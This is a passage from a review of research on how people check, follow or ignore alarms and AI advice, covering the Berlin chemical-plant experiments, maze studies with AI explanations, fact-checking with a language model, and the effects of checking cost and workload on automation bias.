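This adjustment worked. By the last of three ten-minute blocks, the four groups with alarms detected similar shares of malfunctions, including those the alarm announced. But the adjustment took effort. Students with the least reliable alarm were better than the others at first at keeping a moving cursor on target, but lost this lead as they spent more time on the gauges. Students with the most reliable alarm caught only about half of the malfunctions their alarm missed, while those with the least reliable alarm caught three quarters, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

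### Why a possible miss prompts more checks

Operators usually accepted a 10% risk of a needless rework but paid for a check to avoid a 10% risk of missing a bad container, although both mistakes cost the same.

Participants may have feared misses more than the points warranted, or they may have minded a mistake less when the system had advised it. Manzey and colleagues compare this tolerance for advised mistakes to action bias, a preference for acting over doing nothing, which other researchers had described in goalkeepers facing penalty kicks.

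These explanations are hard to separate with red lights, because a person who ignores one both contradicts the aid and risks a miss. Green lights separate them, because a person who accepts one agrees with the aid but still risks a miss. In Experiment 1, operators whose aid had an NPV of 0.41 should have reworked the containers with green lights if they feared misses. Most of them still let some through, which suggests that they were reluctant to contradict the aid. In Experiment 2, however, operators checked about 40% of green lights at an NPV of 0.93, when accepting one carried only a 7% risk of error, which looks more like fear of a miss.

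Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, tried to remove the sense of danger by giving participants a low-risk monitoring task and calling the aid an "assistant system" instead of an alarm. Its cues were right 90% of the time for one group and 10% of the time for the other. The pattern was almost identical to the earlier one. People whose cues were usually wrong put much effort into checking, while those whose cues were usually right did not. Günzler and Manzey take this as support for a general bias toward following automated advice, whatever the risk.

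A later experiment found that the sense of danger matters in some conditions. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), Wiczorek and Meyer showed 72 students in Israel a blurred picture of nine digits for one second and asked whether it contained a 3. An aid also gave an answer. Students could then decide, or give up two points to see the picture for another three seconds. They gained ten points for a correct decision and lost ten for a wrong one. The researchers told half the students that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the other half that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid.

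The students paid for a second look more often when they thought they were screening for cancer. The difference came mainly from students whose aid gave many false alarms (a PPV of 0.6 and an NPV of 0.8). With the other two aids, the cancer story made little difference. One of these had a PPV and an NPV of 0.8, so its two answers were equally reliable, but students still took a second look more often when it reported that there was no 3.

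Wiczorek and Meyer see this as evidence that people are especially unwilling to miss something. A bias toward following the aid would not explain it, because students were following the aid whichever of its answers they accepted. A simpler possibility is that someone who has seen a 3 can be sure it is there, while someone who has not seen one in a blurred picture after one second may have overlooked it. The same applied to the students sorting tissue, whose pictures either contained a 3 or did not.

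The asymmetry doesn't seem to extend to every decision about warnings. Ugarov and colleagues studied how people value warning signals of different quality. Their results best fit a rule of thumb in which people don't distinguish between false alarms and misses. People may treat the two errors alike when they assess a warning system but differently when they see a red light. The experiments so far are consistent with both fear of misses and reluctance to contradict an aid, and operators may well have had both.

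### Whether the operators checked too much

Manzey and colleagues call the frequent checks at low PPVs a sort of "over-checking", because they take time that operators could have spent on orders. Whether the term is fair depends on how much time a check takes.

The lower estimate comes from the orders that operators lost. At PPVs of 0.5 or less, operators sent 14.16 fewer orders per block in Experiment 2 than in Experiment 1, which lost them about 21 points. They had about 47 alarms per block on average, so if they checked every one, they lost about 0.45 points per check. The higher estimate, about 1.15 points, is what operators in Experiment 1 earned from orders in an average eight seconds.

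| | PPV 0.1 | PPV 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that a check is worth | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Gain or loss per check at a price of 0.45 | −0.05 | +0.75 |
| Gain or loss per check at a price of 1.15 | −0.75 | +0.05 |

Operators with a PPV of 0.3 were therefore not over-checking at either cost per check. At a PPV of 0.1, whether they were over-checking depends on that cost. An operator who checked all 42 alarms in a block would avoid about four misses and so save 16 points. The checks would cost about 19 points at the lower rate, close to breaking even, and about 48 at the higher one. Checking at the higher rate would be justified only if the operator felt that a miss was as bad as losing 11.5 points, nearly three times the actual penalty.

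Operators whose alarms had a PPV of 0.7 left many of them unchecked, although a check was worth up to 1.2 points to them as well. This may have been a bigger mistake than checking every alarm at a PPV of 0.1, at least when fewer points were deducted for a check. In that condition, operators at 0.7 gave up about 23 points per block if they followed half of their 62 alarms without checking, while operators at 0.1 lost only about 2 by checking everything. When the deduction was larger, operators lost less than 2 points through unchecked alarms at 0.7 and about 31 through excess checks at 0.1.

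The asymmetry remains whatever a check costs. Operators with a PPV of 0.9 checked too little when a check cost less than 0.4 points, and those with a PPV of 0.1 checked too much when it cost more.

The lower estimate may still be too high, because operators also spent time checking green lights. If they checked none at an NPV of 0.98 and about 40% at 0.93 and 0.86, they made around 60 checks per block, each taking time worth roughly 0.35 points. On that estimate, a check was just worthwhile even for an alarm with a PPV of 0.1, but not for a green light with an NPV of 0.93, where it gained at most 0.28 points. "Over-checking" may therefore describe the checks on some green lights better than those on red ones.

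The drop in orders may understate how much checking interfered with ordering. Checks on 47 alarms would take more than six minutes, almost half of a 13-minute block, but operators sent only 19% fewer orders. Besides working faster between checks, they may have used the pauses between order requests. The next container may also have waited while an operator looked at the data. A check took about as long as the average interval between containers in Experiment 1. If containers did wait, blocks with many checks lasted longer and gave operators extra time for orders, which made the drop smaller. Operators in Experiment 2 could also earn a larger bonus, which may have made them work harder at both tasks.

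### How far the results apply

The participants were students who had worked with the alarm for less than an hour, and they dealt with one alarm at a time. A real control room may have several related alarms, and experienced operators know more about a situation than the share of past alarms that were true. Manzey and colleagues point out that people outside the laboratory rarely know the exact consequences of a miss or a false alarm, and that a miss is often much worse. Because both errors carried the same loss in Experiment 1, more people may have ignored alarms than would in a real plant.

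In the experiments, responding to a red light took only a click or two. In a real plant, an operator who follows an alarm may have to shut down equipment or send someone to inspect it, so the experiments may overstate how readily people follow alarms with a high PPV. People also have more reason to check an alarm when acting on it takes more work than checking it, even if the alarm is usually right.

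The check was unusually good because the heat image always showed the true state of the container. Operators who checked an alarm with a PPV of 0.1 could be certain they would not miss a bad container. If the image had sometimes been wrong, they would have spent the same eight seconds and still risked a mistake. Manzey and colleagues leave open how much uncertainty a check has to remove before people stop ignoring alarms.

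## What happens when checking costs more or less

If people weigh the time and effort of checking against its benefit, they should check less often when checking takes longer. In Experiment 3 of the Berlin series, a check took almost twice as long as before, but operators checked nearly as often. In experiments with AI advice, the effort of checking sometimes made a much clearer difference.

### From eight seconds to fourteen

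Manzey and colleagues recruited 60 new students for Experiment 3, 12 for each PPV. They kept the plant, the alarm and the points from Experiment 2 and changed only the check. Operators now needed a container's pressure as well as its temperature to be sure whether the alarm was right. They chose the container from a menu, waited two seconds for the pressure to appear, compared it with the correct value, and clicked to rework the container or let it pass. The whole check took about 14 seconds.

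Checking was still the most common response at every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7, and it dropped considerably only at 0.9. The researchers had expected operators to go back to ignoring alarms that were usually false and following alarms that were usually true, but most didn't. Only three of the 60 operators ignored more than 80% of their alarms. At a PPV of 0.9, six of the 12 operators followed at least 90% of alarms without checking, compared with five of 16 in the second block of Experiment 2. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

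Manzey and colleagues write in their abstract that access to a check reduced the cry-wolf effect regardless of the effort it took. That fairly describes how many alarms people ignored, but people made fewer checks when checking took more effort. The researchers compared the two experiments directly and found a statistically significant drop in checks of both alarms and green lights. After allowing for differences between the PPV groups, the change of experiment accounted for about 3.4% of the variation in how often people checked alarms and 8.5% for green lights (partial eta squared of 0.034 and 0.085). The test statistics imply that checks of alarms fell by a little over a third of a standard deviation and checks of green lights by about six tenths.

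Practice may explain some of this drop. Operators in Experiment 3 worked through one block of 100 containers, while the figures for Experiment 2 are averages over two blocks, and operators there ignored fewer alarms in the second. The two experiments also had separately recruited participants, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The cost model predicts that a longer check should discourage checking most when alarms are almost always true or almost always false. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that the drop in checking depended on the PPV. People ignored slightly more alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and followed slightly more at 0.7, as predicted, but these trends were not statistically significant. With only 12 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

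### What the longer check cost the operators

Operators in Experiment 3 sent an average of 58.98 correct chemical orders, even though the extra six seconds should have left them less time for ordering. Operators in Experiment 2 sent an average of 58.78 in their first block, when they had had the same amount of practice.

It is hard to see how they could have done this if a block still lasted 13 minutes. The table shows how much time an operator would have had for each order after checking 40 alarms.

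| | Eight-second check | 14-second check |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on 40 checks | 320 seconds | 560 seconds |
| Time left in a 13-minute block | 460 seconds | 220 seconds |
| Time available for each of 59 orders | 7.8 seconds | 3.7 seconds |

In Experiment 1, operators who could not check and whose alarms were true half the time or less sent an order about every ten seconds. The operators in Experiment 3 are unlikely to have repeatedly sent one in under four seconds.

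A more likely explanation is that the containers waited during a check, which would also fit Experiment 2. Manzey and colleagues don't state whether this happened, but other details suggest it did. Containers arrived about every ten seconds and stayed for only five. If they had kept coming, an operator in the middle of a 14-second check would often have missed the next one, and the number of ignored alarms would have risen sharply. The number of orders also didn't differ significantly between the PPV groups, although some groups checked far more alarms than others.

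If the containers did wait, a longer check required more clicks, more concentration and a longer session, but lost operators hardly any points. The estimate that a 14-second check lost them two points would then be much too high, because it assumed that every second came out of ordering time. At two points per check, operators would have broken even by checking alarms with a PPV of 0.5 and lost points by checking any others. Their persistence in checking looks irrational under that estimate, but much less so if the longer check lost them about as many points as the shorter one. Experiment 3 is therefore good evidence that people will put up with a more tedious check, but weak evidence about what they do when checking reduces their output.

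The drop in orders between Experiments 1 and 2 still needs explaining. Operators may have lost time whenever they interrupted a sum to make a check and had to start it again, and this loss would be about the same whether the check was short or long.

### Why people gave up checks of green lights more readily

The cost model roughly predicts the larger drop for green lights, because many of those checks were worth so little that slightly more effort could outweigh the gain. In the three groups with the most reliable green lights, checking one was worth at most 0.56 points, while checking an alarm was worth at least 1.2 points in three of the five groups.

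The two lights also require different actions from operators who don't check. They can accept a green light without doing anything, but have to stop and click to accept a red one. Because they have already interrupted an order to respond to the red light, they may find it easier to go on to check than when a green light lets them keep working.

At the lowest NPV, where 59% of green lights were wrong, two of the 12 operators reworked more than 90% of the containers with green lights without checking them. Almost nobody had done this in Experiment 2. Since most of these containers did need rework, the two operators may have accepted some needless rework to avoid the longer check.

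Other studies also suggest that people treat checking an alarm differently from checking an "all clear". Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from earlier experiments and found that people checked more as an aid became less reliable. Checking increased more steeply as "all clear" signals got worse than as alarms got worse (slopes of −0.90 and −0.52), though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). In the Berlin results, people were also quicker to stop checking "all clear" signals than alarms when checking took more work. Checks may be more sensitive to circumstances of every kind when there is no alarm, because nothing prompts people to make them.

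### When checking means doing the task

In the chemical plant, a check was a separate procedure with its own button. With many other aids, the only way to check an answer is to work it out again. In one such case, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology gave 16 adults aged 65 to 74 and 16 aged 18 to 28 a counting task with an imperfect decision aid. They varied the cost of an error and the cost of verification. They classed a participant as relying on the aid if the participant agreed with it without counting by hand.

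People relied on the aid less when errors cost more, as the cost model predicts. But the researchers also reported that people relied on it more when verification cost less, the opposite of what the model predicts. This may be a slip in wording, since the researchers concluded that people, especially the younger ones, adjusted to the costs. The experiment is therefore more reliable evidence about the cost of errors than about the cost of verification.

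Rogers's *Progress Report Summary* appears to describe the same experiment. Overall, older and younger adults did not differ significantly in how much they relied on the aid, but younger adults were more likely to change their behavior when the costs changed. The researchers suggested that older adults were less able to keep track of the changing costs, and advised designers to state the costs openly. If that is right, some people might respond weakly to the cost of checking only because they haven't noticed it.

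Overall, participants did more of the counting themselves than was worthwhile, when they should have relied more on the aid. Some of the Berlin operators also made checks that gained them little or nothing. Unnecessary checking is easy to overlook when researchers count only the errors people fail to catch.

### Mazes with a simulated AI

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort of checking over a much wider range. They recruited participants online and asked them which of a maze's four possible exits could be reached from the start. An AI suggested an exit, and in some conditions it also highlighted the path it had supposedly taken. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall, so participants who saw the path could check it by looking for a crossing, without solving the maze.

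The researchers simulated the AI, choosing in advance which suggestions would be wrong. They set its accuracy at 80%, close to the 83.5% that people had reached alone in pilot tests. They did not tell participants this figure, but let them practise with the AI and see whether each answer was right. Participants got no feedback during the main task. These precautions were meant to keep trust constant, so that any change in overreliance would come from the effort or the reward.

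The five studies, published in 2023, involved 731 people in all. Their samples add up to more than that, so some people's data must have counted in more than one study.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied or measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | The path reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| 2 and 3 | 340 and 286 | How easy the explanation was to check | Easier explanations reduced overreliance more |
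| 4 | 114 | Payment for a correct answer | Overreliance fell as the payment rose |
| 5 | 76 | How much money an explanation was worth to people | People valued it more in harder mazes and when it was easier to check |

In the first study, the mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. When people saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in the medium mazes than in the small ones. The suggestions were equally reliable at both sizes, but checking one meant solving the maze, which was harder at the medium size.

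The highlighted path made no notable difference in the small mazes, as the researchers had predicted. They had expected it to help in the medium mazes, but it did not. In the largest mazes only, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the exit alone. They also gave more correct answers overall, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

The estimate for the largest mazes is based on only a few AI mistakes per person. Because these mazes took so long, the researchers halved the number each person saw. That left about 15 in the main task, of which three would have had a wrong suggestion. One person's overreliance could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the result depends on averaging over the 170 people who saw these mazes.

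### Why an explanation can fail to help

An explanation gives people another way to check an answer, but it doesn't remove the option of accepting the answer unread. Suppose that doing the task alone takes effort t, checking the explanation takes effort e, and both always reveal the right answer. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked takes no effort but leads to an average loss of (1 − p) × F, where p is the chance that the AI is right and F is the cost of a mistake. In this simplified version of the argument by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the explanation changes what a person does only if:

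e < (1 − p) × F < t

If t is below the expected loss, the person will make the effort to get the answer right with or without an explanation. If e is above the expected loss, the person will accept the AI's answer either way. The table gives invented examples for someone who would spend up to 20 seconds to avoid the risk of a mistake.

| Task | Doing it alone | Checking the explanation | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
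|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | Solves the maze | Checks the path |
| Question about a long text | 60 seconds | 50 seconds | Accepts the answer | Accepts the answer |
| Large maze | 90 seconds | 10 seconds | Accepts the answer | Checks the path |

The explanation saves five seconds in the first case and ten in the second, but overreliance stays the same in both. In the third case, it helps a person catch a wrong answer they would otherwise have accepted.

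People differ in how long they will spend checking. Suppose that 60% would spend ten seconds to avoid a mistake and 15% would spend 90. For the large maze, the explanation cuts checking time from 90 seconds to ten, so an extra 45% of people would check. For the question about the text, it cuts the time only from 60 seconds to 50, so the only extra people who would check are those willing to spend 50 seconds but not 60. There are probably few of them, and an experiment with an ordinary number of participants might find no effect.

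Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that much earlier research used tasks like the question about a text. In one such experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its estimate by listing the ingredients with their calories. Checking this explanation meant estimating the calories in each ingredient and adding them up, which was about as much work as judging the whole meal. People who didn't want to do the work twice would have ignored such an explanation, even if they were neither biased nor too trusting.

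The medium mazes fit this account less well. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the path to save enough effort there to make a difference, but it didn't. The gap between t and e may have been too small, or people may have been willing to solve a medium maze anyway. The account is compatible with either an effect or no effect unless researchers first measure how much effort each option takes and how much people are willing to make.

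### Making the explanation easier to check

In the second and third studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues changed the AI's explanation. One version listed the path in words ("left, up, right" and so on), so people had to trace it through the maze themselves. Two others made mistakes easier to spot than the ordinary highlighted path did, either by ending the highlighting at the wall the AI had wrongly crossed or by turning it blue beyond that wall. The less effort an explanation took to check, the more it reduced overreliance.

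The versions that pointed to the mistake are useful for testing the theory but would be hard to reproduce in a real product, because a program that could detect where its path crossed a wall would not normally suggest that path. The researchers also made sure that every explanation of a wrong answer contained a visible mistake. A real AI system can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, and people may then check the explanation easily and still miss the error.

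For the fifth study, Vasconcelos and colleagues adapted a method called cognitive effort discounting. In its usual form, people choose between a demanding task for a fixed payment and an easier one for less money. The experimenter adjusts the smaller payment until they have no preference. The difference between the two payments is the amount they would give up to avoid the extra effort. With their adapted version, the researchers found that people valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to check and when the mazes were harder.

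People who give up money for an easier explanation have noticed that it saves effort and care about the saving. This supports the cost account in a way that counts of wrong answers can't, because a blue line might help someone catch more mistakes simply by attracting attention. But people who make this trade may not weigh effort this way for every maze, since the method asks them to compare efforts and payments they might otherwise never think about.

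Making checks easier also seems to have fewer side effects than making people slow down. In an earlier experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, measures such as a delay reduced overreliance, but participants also accepted correct advice less often and did no better than people without an AI. They also performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. By contrast, a highlighted path in a large maze helps people reject wrong suggestions and gives them a reason to accept correct ones.

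### Evidence one click away

Mazes are unusual because a person can see at a glance that a path is wrong. To check a factual claim, people usually have to read something. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied this kind of checking with 208 online participants, who each judged eight claims taken from professional fact-checking websites. A language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, labelled each claim true or false and gave a level of certainty. The two documents it had used for each verdict were on the same screen, and participants could open them with a click.

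One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, such as a disagreement between the documents. A third group saw the verdict and the certainty score without an explanation. Participants then chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim.

Most participants named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain, and with or without an explanation. People who saw an explanation used the documents less often, but turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. Those who said they trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who said they trusted it less tended to use the documents.

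People who were given an explanation could check the verdict against either the explanation or the documents, and many settled for the explanation, which was quicker, when it seemed good enough. But the explanation comes from the same model as the verdict, so it is less likely than the documents to expose a mistake. An explanation can therefore make checking quicker but also lead people to check less thoroughly.

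The documents were easier to reach than the sources behind most AI answers. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an AI's answers linked to outside pages, and people opened at least one link only 22–28% of the time. They suggest that putting the evidence in the same window removes some of the effort of following links. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, because every group had the documents in the same window. The two studies also used different tasks, and Warren and colleagues asked participants which information they had used, which may have drawn attention to the evidence.

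Two features of the task also encouraged caution. Participants could turn down the AI's verdict by choosing "do more research" without having to do any, whereas a journalist who made the same choice might spend an afternoon on it. Participants also knew that they were assessing an AI system, so examining its evidence was almost the task itself.

In a trial run of the experiment, people had the evidence in front of them and unlimited time to decide whether each claim was true. After three sessions, the researchers noticed that people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation, preferring to judge the claims for themselves. The researchers added the time limit and changed the question partly to make people consider the AI at all.

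### Why cost matters in some settings and not in others

A change in the time or effort a check takes matters only if it crosses the limit of what a person is willing to spend. If a check takes either eight or 14 seconds, someone willing to spend 20 seconds on an alarm will check it in both cases, and someone willing to spend only five won't check it in either. Only people with a limit between eight and 14 seconds will change their behavior, and there may not be many of them. In the large mazes, the highlighted path probably saved far more than six seconds' worth of effort per check, so more people's limits would have fallen within the range.

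People also have more reason to skip a check when they benefit from the time saved. Most of the maze solvers received a flat four dollars for about 20 minutes' work, so they could earn more per hour by accepting suggestions unchecked and finishing sooner. The Berlin students had to work through all 100 containers, and if they could do so at their own pace, skipping a check gained them no extra points. A longer check would therefore put off the maze solvers more than the students, even if both groups disliked effort equally. Employees paid by the case are like the maze solvers, while those paid by the hour are closer to the students unless they have other work waiting.

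How much effort people will spend on checking depends on the stakes. In the maze studies, most participants lost nothing for a wrong answer, and when the researchers paid more for correct answers, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The Berlin operators lost points for every mistake and played control room staff in what they knew was a simulated chemical plant. If they also felt that a miss was worse than the lost points alone, they may have been willing to spend well over 14 seconds checking an alarm. They would have been willing to spend less time checking green lights, where a miss was much less likely in most groups, so more of them would have stopped checking those when the check became longer.

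The alternatives to checking also differ. Operators who didn't want to check an alarm could follow or ignore it, and both took almost no time. Maze solvers who didn't trust a suggestion had to find the exit themselves, so an explanation that took little effort to use saved them a lot of work. In the plant, even a very quick check would have taken longer than following or ignoring the alarm, so the main reason to check was to prevent mistakes.

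None of these studies measured how often the same people check at many different costs, so the cost at which people stop checking is unknown. An experiment to find it would need to keep the stakes and the aid's accuracy fixed, charge a known price for each check, and raise that price in small steps. If people weigh costs, each person should stop checking at a fairly consistent price, and that price should be higher when a mistake would be worse.

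People might also need time to learn how useful checking is. In Schuler's experiment, 125 people used an automated aid to look for threats in images while also doing a tracking task. They found out after each trial whether they had been right, and over the session their choices moved closer to the strategy Schuler had calculated was best. The Berlin operators got such feedback only during practice, before they had to fit checks around their orders, and the maze solvers got none in the main task. Without this feedback, people can feel the effort of checking but have to guess how many mistakes it prevents.

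## How other work changes the choice

In the last of the Berlin experiments, the check took eight seconds again, but operators also had a third task. They gave up about twice as many checks as they had when the check became longer, and which ones they gave up depended on how reliable the alarm was.

### A third task in the control room

Manzey and colleagues recruited 60 new students for Experiment 4, again 12 for each PPV, and gave them one block of 100 containers. Besides judging containers and ordering chemicals, the students now had to replace used coolant in different parts of the plant. They opened and closed valves in a fixed order until a tank had emptied and refilled, clicked a button, and went on to the next set of tanks. Each exchange took at least 40 seconds, however fast they clicked, and earned 7.5 points.

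| PPV | Most common response with one other task (Experiment 2) | Most common response with two other tasks (Experiment 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Check | Ignore |
| 0.3 | Check | Check |
| 0.5 | Check | Check |
| 0.7 | Check | Follow |
| 0.9 | Follow | Follow |

The extra work made people ignore more alarms when alarms were usually false and follow more when they were usually true. At a PPV of 0.1, three of the 12 students ignored more than 90% of their alarms, while none of the 16 students with the same alarms had done so in Experiment 2. The cry-wolf effect returned even though the students could still find out for certain whether an alarm was true.

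Students also checked fewer green lights. At an NPV of 0.93, they checked about 9%, compared with about 40% in Experiment 2. Even at an NPV of 0.72, when more than a quarter of the green lights were wrong, they checked only about 30%.

After allowing for differences between the PPV groups, the change from Experiment 2 to Experiment 4 accounted for about 13% of the variation in how often people checked alarms (partial eta squared = 0.133). Judging from the test statistics, checks of alarms fell by about three quarters of a standard deviation, roughly twice as much as with the longer check in Experiment 3. The fall also varied with the PPV, an interaction that was statistically significant here but not in Experiment 3.

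These comparisons, like those between Experiments 2 and 3, are weakened by using separate groups with different amounts of practice. With 12 people per group, three people who ignored nearly everything make up a quarter of the group. The researchers didn't report how heavy the students found the workload, so the only measure is the number of tasks.

### Why giving up some checks was more rational

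Manzey and colleagues write that the heavier workload made people's choices somewhat more rational when alarms or green lights were very reliable or very unreliable.

A student whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 could score more by ignoring them than by checking them. Ignoring all 42 alarms in a block lost about 16 points, while checking them all took 336 seconds. Students in Experiment 4 earned roughly 163 points from other work, averaging about 50 correct orders and 12 coolant exchanges. If a block lasted 13 minutes, they earned about 0.21 points a second, so 336 seconds of other work were worth about 70 points. Ignoring the alarms would have scored more even if only a quarter of the checking time had been taken from other work.

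The case for giving up checks is weaker at a PPV of 0.7. By the same estimate, an eight-second check lost a student up to 1.7 points and gained at most 1.2. Following the alarms without checking was therefore better if most of the checking time was taken from other work. But a tank kept draining or filling while the student looked at a container, so some checks didn't delay any coolant. If the average check lost less than 1.2 points, these students should have kept checking.

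Checks were also worth up to 1.2 points to students whose alarm had a PPV of 0.3, but the mistake they risked by not checking was a miss. They mostly continued to check, while those whose alarm had a PPV of 0.7 mostly followed it. Under the experiment's scoring, no single number of points given up for a check would make both groups' choices right. Even with the heavier workload, students were therefore more willing to check when the possible mistake was a miss, as in the earlier experiments.

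### Busy people in other experiments

Manzey and colleagues had reason to expect both changes. They cite *Behavioural implications of alarm mistrust as a function of task workload* (2000), in which Bliss and Dunn gave people concurrent tasks to increase their workload. When many alarms were false, the cry-wolf effect was stronger in people with more to do.

Bliss later studied workload in an experiment that let people check warnings. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005), 30 students kept a moving target in position and used pumps to manage fuel-like resources, while a second screen at a right angle to the first warned of engine problems. To check a warning, students had to look away from their main tasks, press a key, and read the oil temperature and pressure. They then either reset the engine or cancelled.

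Each session lasted 30 minutes. For the first and last seven and a half minutes, students controlled the target by hand and dealt with pump failures. In between, an autopilot controlled the target and no pumps failed. Each student worked under both workloads, so there was no need to compare separate groups, as the Berlin study did. Because the busy periods came at both ends of the session, the effects of steady improvement or growing tiredness should also have roughly cancelled out.

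Students checked 51% of warnings when they had less to do and 40% when they had more. These averages cover two sessions with different alarms. One alarm gave identical warnings, and 18% of them were true. The other gave a yellow warning when a problem was unlikely and a red one when it was likely. We can calculate the expected result of each choice from the scoring, assuming students read the gauges correctly and leaving out any loss on the other tasks.

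| Warning | Share true | Average points for ignoring it | Average points for checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical warnings | 18% | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Yellow warning | 5% | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Red warning | 88% | −2.50 | 2.63 |

Checking one of the identical warnings gained only about a quarter of a point, so a small loss on the other tasks could cancel the benefit. Checking a red warning gained more than five points. If people weigh these gains against the losses, extra work should make them give up checks of identical warnings more readily than checks of red ones. The results fit this prediction. Students checked 80% of the true warnings when the alarm used two colors and 56% when the warnings were identical, and the difference was greater when they were busy.

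Manzey and colleagues cite two other experiments in which a higher workload made people follow decision aids more, though the aids were right only about 60–70% of the time (Biros, Daly and Gunsch, 2004; McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2011).

*Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002), a master's thesis that Biros supervised, describes an experiment that evidently formed the basis of the article by Biros and his co-authors. Daly asked 40 people, most of them Air Force graduate students, to direct fighter aircraft in a simulation. A program recommended which aircraft to send against which target. Participants could accept its recommendations with a click or direct each aircraft themselves, which took at least three clicks and some positioning with the mouse. To create a high workload, Daly gave them about two and a half times as many aircraft to manage and to fight.

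Half of the participants also read that an enemy had tampered with the program and that its recommendations had become about 15% less effective and reliable. The table gives the results for the four groups of ten people. Daly measured trust with a questionnaire on a scale from one to six.

| | Recommendations accepted, low workload | Recommendations accepted, high workload | Trust, low workload | Trust, high workload |
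|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning about tampering | 82% | 84% | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Warning about tampering | 42% | 62% | 3.5 | 3.4 |

A higher workload made people accept far more of the advice they distrusted, but it did not make them trust it more. People who had no reason to be suspicious already accepted advice at a high rate, and this hardly changed.

The participants who accepted more advice weren't necessarily making more mistakes. Daly had changed only the written briefing, and the program worked equally well in all four groups. Participants also had no quick way to check a recommendation. They could direct the aircraft by hand instead, but this took more work as the number of aircraft grew, while a single menu command still accepted every current recommendation. The cost account predicts this result when the alternative to following advice takes more work.

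### Whether workload only raises the price of a check

In the cost model, more work affects the choice by making each second more valuable. If that is its only effect, workload isn't a separate cause, and a designer could get the same result by changing how long checks take. The evidence supports part of this view.

The pattern of the Berlin results is the best argument for it. If the coolant task had simply kept students' attention away from the alarms, students should have ignored more of them at every PPV, since any alarm left unanswered for five seconds counted as ignored. But ignored alarms remained rare at PPVs from 0.3 to 0.9. Students still noticed the alarms and had time to click, and most of the additional alarms they ignored deserved little attention. However, a red light with a message is hard to overlook, and extra work may do more to keep people from noticing a gauge that gives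 no signal.

The sizes of the effects are harder to explain. In the time a check took, students could have earned about 2 points from other work in Experiment 3 and about 1.7 in Experiment 4. By this measure, the longer check should have discouraged checking more than the third task did, but it had about half the effect.

If the containers waited during checks, as the results of Experiment 3 suggest, neither change made students lose much time, but each check still interrupted them. With two other tasks, a student who returned from a check might have had to recall which valve came next as well as redo a sum. More work may therefore make a check take more effort even when it doesn't make students lose more points. The scoring doesn't include this effort, and a faster check might barely reduce it.

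Workload could also affect people's choices without their weighing any costs. People with too much to do might fall back on a simple rule, such as following alarms that are mostly true and ignoring those that are mostly false, which would produce much the same results as a careful calculation. They might also forget that they can check. Daly describes an earlier simulation by Fields (2001), in which participants could contact another source to verify suspicious information. Some said afterwards that they had been too busy to do so, which is consistent with weighing costs. Others said they had forgotten about the option, which would mean they didn't weigh the cost of using it.

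Manzey and colleagues suggest that students in Experiment 4 began to trust the system's output more, but they didn't measure trust, and the suggestion fits only some of the results. Students who ignored most of their alarms at a PPV of 0.1 did not seem to trust them more. In Daly's experiment, people used the program more while their trust in it stayed about the same, so people can follow an aid more without trusting it more. Trust may still change under other conditions, as the title of one study reports: *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk* (2020).

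Busy people may also make more mistakes when they check, such as misreading a gauge. The Berlin check was too easy to reveal this. A second demand on attention doesn't always impair judgment, though. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, people tried to recognize faked voices without AI advice, and a second stimulus presented at the same time could improve their performance.

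Two changes to the Berlin experiment would help separate these explanations. Researchers could double the points for each chemical order, which would make time more valuable without adding work. They could also add the coolant task but pay nothing for it and tell students it could wait. If checking fell only in the first case, the value of time would explain the effect. If it fell in the second case too, extra demands on attention or memory would be at least part of the cause. The maze and fact-checking tasks could be adapted in the same way, since their participants had only one task at a time.

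### Hard checks without other work

If other work makes checking advice take more effort, a difficult enough check should discourage people from checking even when they have nothing else to do. Many human factors researchers have held that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017) tested this view in *Automation bias and verification complexity*. They searched for studies from 1983 to 2015 in which people made errors while using an automated aid, and included only those in which participants could have checked the aid and done the task by hand. Of 890 papers, 40 qualified, including six about health care.

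In their review, Lyell and Coiera noted whether participants had other tasks and rated how complex it was to verify the aid's output. They found automation bias when participants had only one task as well as when they had several. The single tasks with automation bias usually involved diagnosis, where a person has to work out what is wrong, and complex verification. Fewer involved monitoring, where a person watches for a change. Lyell and Coiera conclude that automation bias appears to depend on cognitive load, the mental effort a decision demands, whether that load comes from one task or several.

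This conclusion fits the cost account. Comparing a gauge with its normal range takes a moment, so people may skip it only when they are busy. Checking a diagnosis may require them to consider the patient's history, test results and several other illnesses, which gives them a reason to skip the check even on a quiet day. In a later paper, Lyell and his co-authors write that the complexity of verifying several tasks at once appears to add up. Several easy checks could then discourage people as much as one difficult check.

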